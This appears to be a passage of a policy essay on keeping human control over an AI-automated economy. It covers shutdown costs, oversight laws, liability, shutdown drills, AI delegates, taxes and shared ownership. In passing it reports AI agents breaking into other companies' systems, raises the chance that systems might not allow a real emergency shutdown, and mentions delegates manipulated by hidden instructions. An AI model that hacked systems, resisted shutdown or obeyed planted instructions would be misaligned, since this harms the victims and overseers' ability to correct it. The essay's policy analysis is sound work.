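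| Stage | Automated share of output (A) | Fraction people could replace (F) | Output lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 20% | 80% | 4% |
| Middle | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Late | 90% | 20% | 72% |

The early loss is about as deep as the American recession of 2007 to 2009, and the middle one is close to the Great Depression. The late loss, 72%, has almost no precedent outside war. Between the early and late stages, the automated share grows 4.5-fold and the part of it that people can't replace grows fourfold, so the loss from stopping grows 18-fold. Both grow for related reasons, as people who no longer do a job forget how and companies scrap the old equipment.

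The formula is rough. It understates the loss if the remaining human work depends on automated electricity or transport, and overstates it if the government can stop one industry at a time and give people a few months to relearn each job.

### The country that stops alone

Rivalry between states makes stopping harder. If one of two equal economies stops at the late stage and the other carries on, the first economy's output falls to 28% of its rival's. If both stop, each loses 72% of its output but neither falls behind the other. Both governments might prefer stopping together to carrying on and still refuse to go first, because neither can be sure the other will follow. At the early stage, a country that went first would still have 96% of its rival's output, which a worried government might accept.

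Kulveit and colleagues expect rivalry between countries to matter long before anyone considers a shutdown. If some countries give up the benefits of AI to protect their citizens' influence, the most powerful economies may be those whose citizens have the least influence. They list countermeasures at the end of the paper, but concede in its summary that "no one has a concrete plausible plan for stopping gradual human disempowerment."

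### Decisions reserved for people

The law can require every company to have people make certain decisions, so that no company loses business to a domestic rival by keeping people in those roles. The European Union's AI Act attempts this. *Article 14* of the Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for their own tendency to rely on it too much, override its output and stop it safely. If a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as a face, two competent people must confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control.

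These duties do not apply yet. According to the law firm Cooley, an amendment postponing them took effect on 27 July 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The duties were delayed partly because the standards bodies twice missed their deadlines. By October they had published only one of the technical standards, on quality management.

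The duties are also meant mainly to protect people from harmful decisions about them. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists high-risk uses such as recruitment software, exam scoring, credit scoring and safety components in critical infrastructure. The battery maker would need human oversight of a program that sorts job applications, but it could let AI choose its suppliers and plan its next factory without it.

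In the United States, most such rules come from the states. On 30 September 2026, California's governor signed a law that bans employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss workers. If an employer relies primarily on such a system, a person must corroborate the result (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, 2026). According to Employment Practices Solutions' *No Robo Bosses (SB 947)* (2026), that person must use information from outside the system, and the law takes effect on 1 July 2027. From then on, the AI manager Luna could not dismiss a San Francisco shop worker on its own. California will also stop lawyers from handing core work such as drafting briefs to AI (Newsroom America, *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections*, 2026).

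Other states require less. In May, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law before it took effect. The new law requires employers to let people correct their data and get a human review after an AI-assisted decision, according to the law firm Jackson Lewis. Bloomberg Law's *Colorado Joins States Favoring AI Disclosure Over Audit Mandates* (2026) describes a wider shift from mandatory bias audits to disclosure.

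Requiring a person to make decisions adds wage costs and takes time, and it fails if the person approves everything. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, quotes a warning that too many people see human oversight as a "panacea". *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act focuses on developers and does not adequately address how a system's design and the setting where it is used cause over-reliance.

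A law that reserved a few large decisions for people, such as whether to build a factory, would probably preserve more control than one that required a person to sign every order. Users of Claude Code approved almost every request for permission but often rejected its plans. California's requirement of outside information is also sensible, because a reviewer who sees only the system's own account has little to check it against.

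### Making someone pay for the damage

Liability gives companies a financial reason to keep checks that mainly protect outsiders, such as the $60 review that the company dropped. If the outsiders could sue for their full loss of $90,000 per uncaught error, the review would pay for itself again even if they won only one case in six. Liability can therefore work even if most victims lose, as long as they have a real chance of winning.

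In the United States, it is unclear whether they would. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) finds essential gaps in liability for AI agents, especially for model developers. The question became urgent after OpenAI and Anthropic models broke into other companies' systems. It was legally unclear who was liable, according to *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* (Stan, 2026). *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House wants to rely on lawsuits instead of new rules, but experts say existing law may not cover rogue agents. Senators from both parties have proposed civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced AI, according to *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* (Law360).

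A German court was more decisive in June 2026, when it held Google liable for the AI-written summaries in its search engine, as Schneier (2026) describes in *AI and Liability*. The court rejected Google's defence that users can check the answers and treated the summaries as an expression of the company's own business. If other courts applied the same reasoning to agents, the battery maker could not escape a claim by blaming its software.

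Stricter liability would make some useful products more expensive or keep them off the market. It would also do little about a gradual loss of human influence, because every contract might be lawful and every customer satisfied, leaving nobody with grounds to sue.

### Staying able to do without the machines

Another remedy, based on the cost formula, is to keep F high. In December 2015, hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine. Crews drove to the substations and switched the equipment back on by hand, restoring power within about six hours. They could do this because the network still had manual controls and staff who knew how to use them.

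An automated economy could preserve this ability by rehearsing shutdowns. Suppose machines produce 90% of output and regular practice raises F from 20% to 50%. Stopping the machines for a year would then reduce output by 45% instead of 72%. Rehearsing a full stop for one week a year would reduce annual output by about 0.9%, and the country would also have to pay the wages of people who stayed in training. On these figures, rehearsals would save more output than they lost, on average, if the chance of needing a year-long shutdown were above about 3% each year. Rehearsing one industry or region at a time would be wiser than stopping everything at once, because essential services such as hospitals could keep their power.

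Companies have little reason to pay for this, so a government would have to require it. Regulators already require pilots and reactor operators to have recent practice.

The bigger difficulty is that there may be no older method to go back to. If AI designed both the battery and the factory, people who once made a different battery by hand would not know how to run the plant. The company would have to keep an older production line working or build only what its engineers could operate, and either could cost far more than a week of lost output. Rehearsals also help only if the systems let people switch them off in a real emergency, and their compliance in a scheduled drill does not prove that they would.

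### Measuring who decides

Governments can't respond to a loss of influence that their statistics don't show. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and how much AI systems spend without supervision. Outside the economy, they would track how much widely read or watched material people still make, and how complex laws have become, since people can't easily control a government whose laws they don't understand. They also suggest tracking how one kind of power turns into another, for example through AI's role in lobbying. Nobody yet knows at what level any of these measures should cause alarm.

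The first official data will be about jobs. Connecticut, New York and California have passed laws that require companies to disclose how AI affects employment, according to the CHRO Association, which represents heads of personnel. California's law requires employers to give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs caused by AI or automation and to report the number of workers affected, according to Amendment's *SB951 California*. The data will help track incomes but not necessarily control, because a company can hand decisions to AI without dismissing anyone.

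Counting human decisions would be easy, but companies could easily manipulate the count by having someone sign whatever the AI drafts. Anthropic's experiment with planted commands suggests a better test, in which inspectors slip a few plainly bad proposals into a company's normal approvals and count how many the reviewers stop. This would show whether the people in charge were still exercising judgement. The proposals would have to be bad in ways that mattered, or reviewers would learn to look only for signs of a planted proposal.

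### An agent for every citizen

If people are too slow to take part in an automated economy, AI systems might take part for them. Kulveit and colleagues propose AI delegates that would represent people's interests faithfully and cope better than people can with the competition that is replacing them. The nurse whose pension fund owns shares in the battery maker has no time to study the company's plans for the river. Her delegate could read the plans overnight, compare them with what she has said she wants, and vote on her behalf if the fund passed the vote on to her. Delegates for thousands of shareholders could also negotiate with the company as a group.

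Giving people AI delegates is the only proposal that would increase their influence without slowing the AI systems down. The delegates might cost little to run, but wealthy people could rent better ones than a nurse could, so a government might have to provide good ones for everyone.

The main risk is that the delegate serves someone else's interests. The nurse would probably check its votes carefully at first and then less and less. Companies might try to manipulate delegates with hidden instructions, as sellers did in Microsoft's simulated market. If most delegates ran on two or three models, one flaw could move millions of votes in the same direction. To look for such flaws, an election authority could give a random sample of citizens time and expert help to decide a question themselves, then compare their answers with their delegates' votes.

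Kulveit and colleagues also warn that giving people more direct influence is not always better. If AI-made culture had changed what voters wanted, a government that followed their votes more closely would follow that change too.

### Taxes that pay people or keep them employed

Kulveit and colleagues propose progressive taxes on the revenue that AI generates, partly to give people an income and partly to subsidise human participation in important sectors. These aims conflict. The battery maker saves $2 million a year by using its purchasing agent. A $1 million tax on the agent would raise money but leave the agent in charge of purchasing. A tax above $2 million would lead the company to bring people back, and would then raise nothing. To keep people in the job, the tax would also have to rise as agents improved and saved more.

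Governments would struggle to determine which revenue AI had generated. The battery maker sells cells that people, robots and software all helped to produce, and it could lower its tax by attributing the revenue to the people. A tax on all profits avoids this problem, but companies that kept their staff would pay it too. Companies could also move profits abroad, although a country could still tax sales within its borders.

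Taxes that fund payments to citizens protect people's income but not their control over the economy. If a battery maker pays half its profit in tax, its AI purchasing agent still chooses the suppliers. Citizens can influence the company only through the government that pays them, and that government no longer needs their work.

### Who should hold the shares

Governments could give people a claim on the machines instead of a payment. In June 2026, Trammell and Ho set out the main options, ordered from the least control over capital to the most.

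| Scheme | What people receive | How they can influence companies |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | What owners choose to give | They have no say |
| Universal basic income | Regular cash from the government | They elect those who tax and regulate companies |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Dividends or services from capital the state owns | The state can also vote as a shareholder |
| Universal basic capital | Shares of their own | They vote as shareholders |
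| Basic capital with kill switches | Equipment of their own | They can direct it, stop it or destroy it |

The first two protect only income, and philanthropy protects it only as long as owners choose to give. A sovereign wealth fund keeps its dividends and votes even if a company moves abroad, but citizens depend on the state to use both well. Alaska's fund has paid residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend roughly in half during a budget crisis, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut.

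If people owned shares themselves, they would not need the state to pass on the money. Trammell and Ho consider three reasons for a government to give people shares rather than cash to buy their own. People might save too little, wide ownership might protect everyone by preventing a few owners from gaining too much political power, and large funds can invest more cheaply than individuals.

Russia tried something similar in the early 1990s, when it gave citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Many sold them cheaply, and managers and a few rich businessmen ended up controlling much of Russian industry. A scheme meant to preserve control would therefore need limits on selling, which Trammell and Ho mention. But those limits would also prevent a family from selling its shares to buy a house.

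The two economists also note that ways of sharing ownership can't be simply ranked by how much control they give people. A democratic wealth fund that used its votes aggressively could influence companies more than millions of small shareholders who never voted. Even a shareholder who votes can't direct a company whose reports nobody can judge. Universal basic capital would help most if it came with delegates or auditors that people had good reason to trust.

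### Slowing down together

Several of these measures would take years to set up, and slowing automation would allow time for them. A government could, for example, issue a limited number of permits each year for factories that run without people. The limit would not have to stop automation, since in some of Korinek and Suh's simulations wages kept growing under fairly rapid automation.

No country limits the speed of automation. California's requirement of 60 days' notice slows it only slightly. *Newsom Sticks It to Trump, Signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that AI executives made an agreement on safety in late September 2026, which President Trump called "morally binding". The agreement did not limit the speed of automation.

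An international limit would remove the disadvantage of stopping alone if countries could check that everyone was complying. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, five powers agreed to cap their battleship fleets, which were too big to hide. The agreement held for more than a decade, but navies shifted their competition to cruisers, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave. Large data centres and robot factories are also hard to hide. But inspectors can't tell from outside whether a person or a program decided to build them, so a treaty could more easily limit the number of machines than the decisions people hand over to them.

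Kulveit and colleagues call measures that restrict AI's influence mostly "stopgaps", because the more value a restriction sacrifices, the more a company gains by evading it. They hope such measures would buy time for better solutions, including faster and more representative democratic procedures, requirements that AI's work in law and science be understandable to people, and markets that forecast the effects of a policy. They also call for research into "ecosystem alignment", the largely unsolved problem of how to keep a whole system of people, companies and AI serving human values.

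### What limits would give up

Strict limits on automation could be very expensive. If automation would let an economy grow by 10% a year and a limit held growth to 4%, output after ten years would be 43% lower than without the limit. The lost output might include medicines and cheap energy, so the limit could also lead to deaths.

Some people also think ordinary institutions can manage the change. One reason for doubt listed by 80,000 Hours is that advanced AI might help people solve the problem by default. Trammell and Ho say the fear of losing government payments may be "too fatalistic", because nearly every developed country already supports many people whose work it does not value highly. Taxpayers sustain such a system because each expects the others to punish anyone who stops paying. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the EU already overregulates high-risk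 AI and that the recent delay only gained time.

How much growth is lost by limiting automation depends on which layer of a company the limits affect. In a battery company, most of the extra output comes from automating the production work, while human control depends more on management, investment and supervision. A rule that let robots run the production line but required people to choose the next factory would give up little growth, because a factory takes years to build anyway. Requiring people to make the decisions would be ruinous in electronic trading, where a rival can act in a fraction of a second. General limits on automation therefore seem harder to justify than rules for slow, important decisions.

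The slowness of institutions is a stronger reason for concern. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and the Act's last rules for high-risk systems will apply in 2028. In 2025, California's governor vetoed an earlier version of the ban on automated firing (Johnson, 2026, *On AI, Newsom gives labor only some of what it demanded*). The new version will take effect nine months after he signed it. If the time horizons of AI agents keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow more than fivefold in those nine months. Courts can sometimes adapt faster. The German judges held Google responsible without having to wait for the AI Act's high-risk rules.
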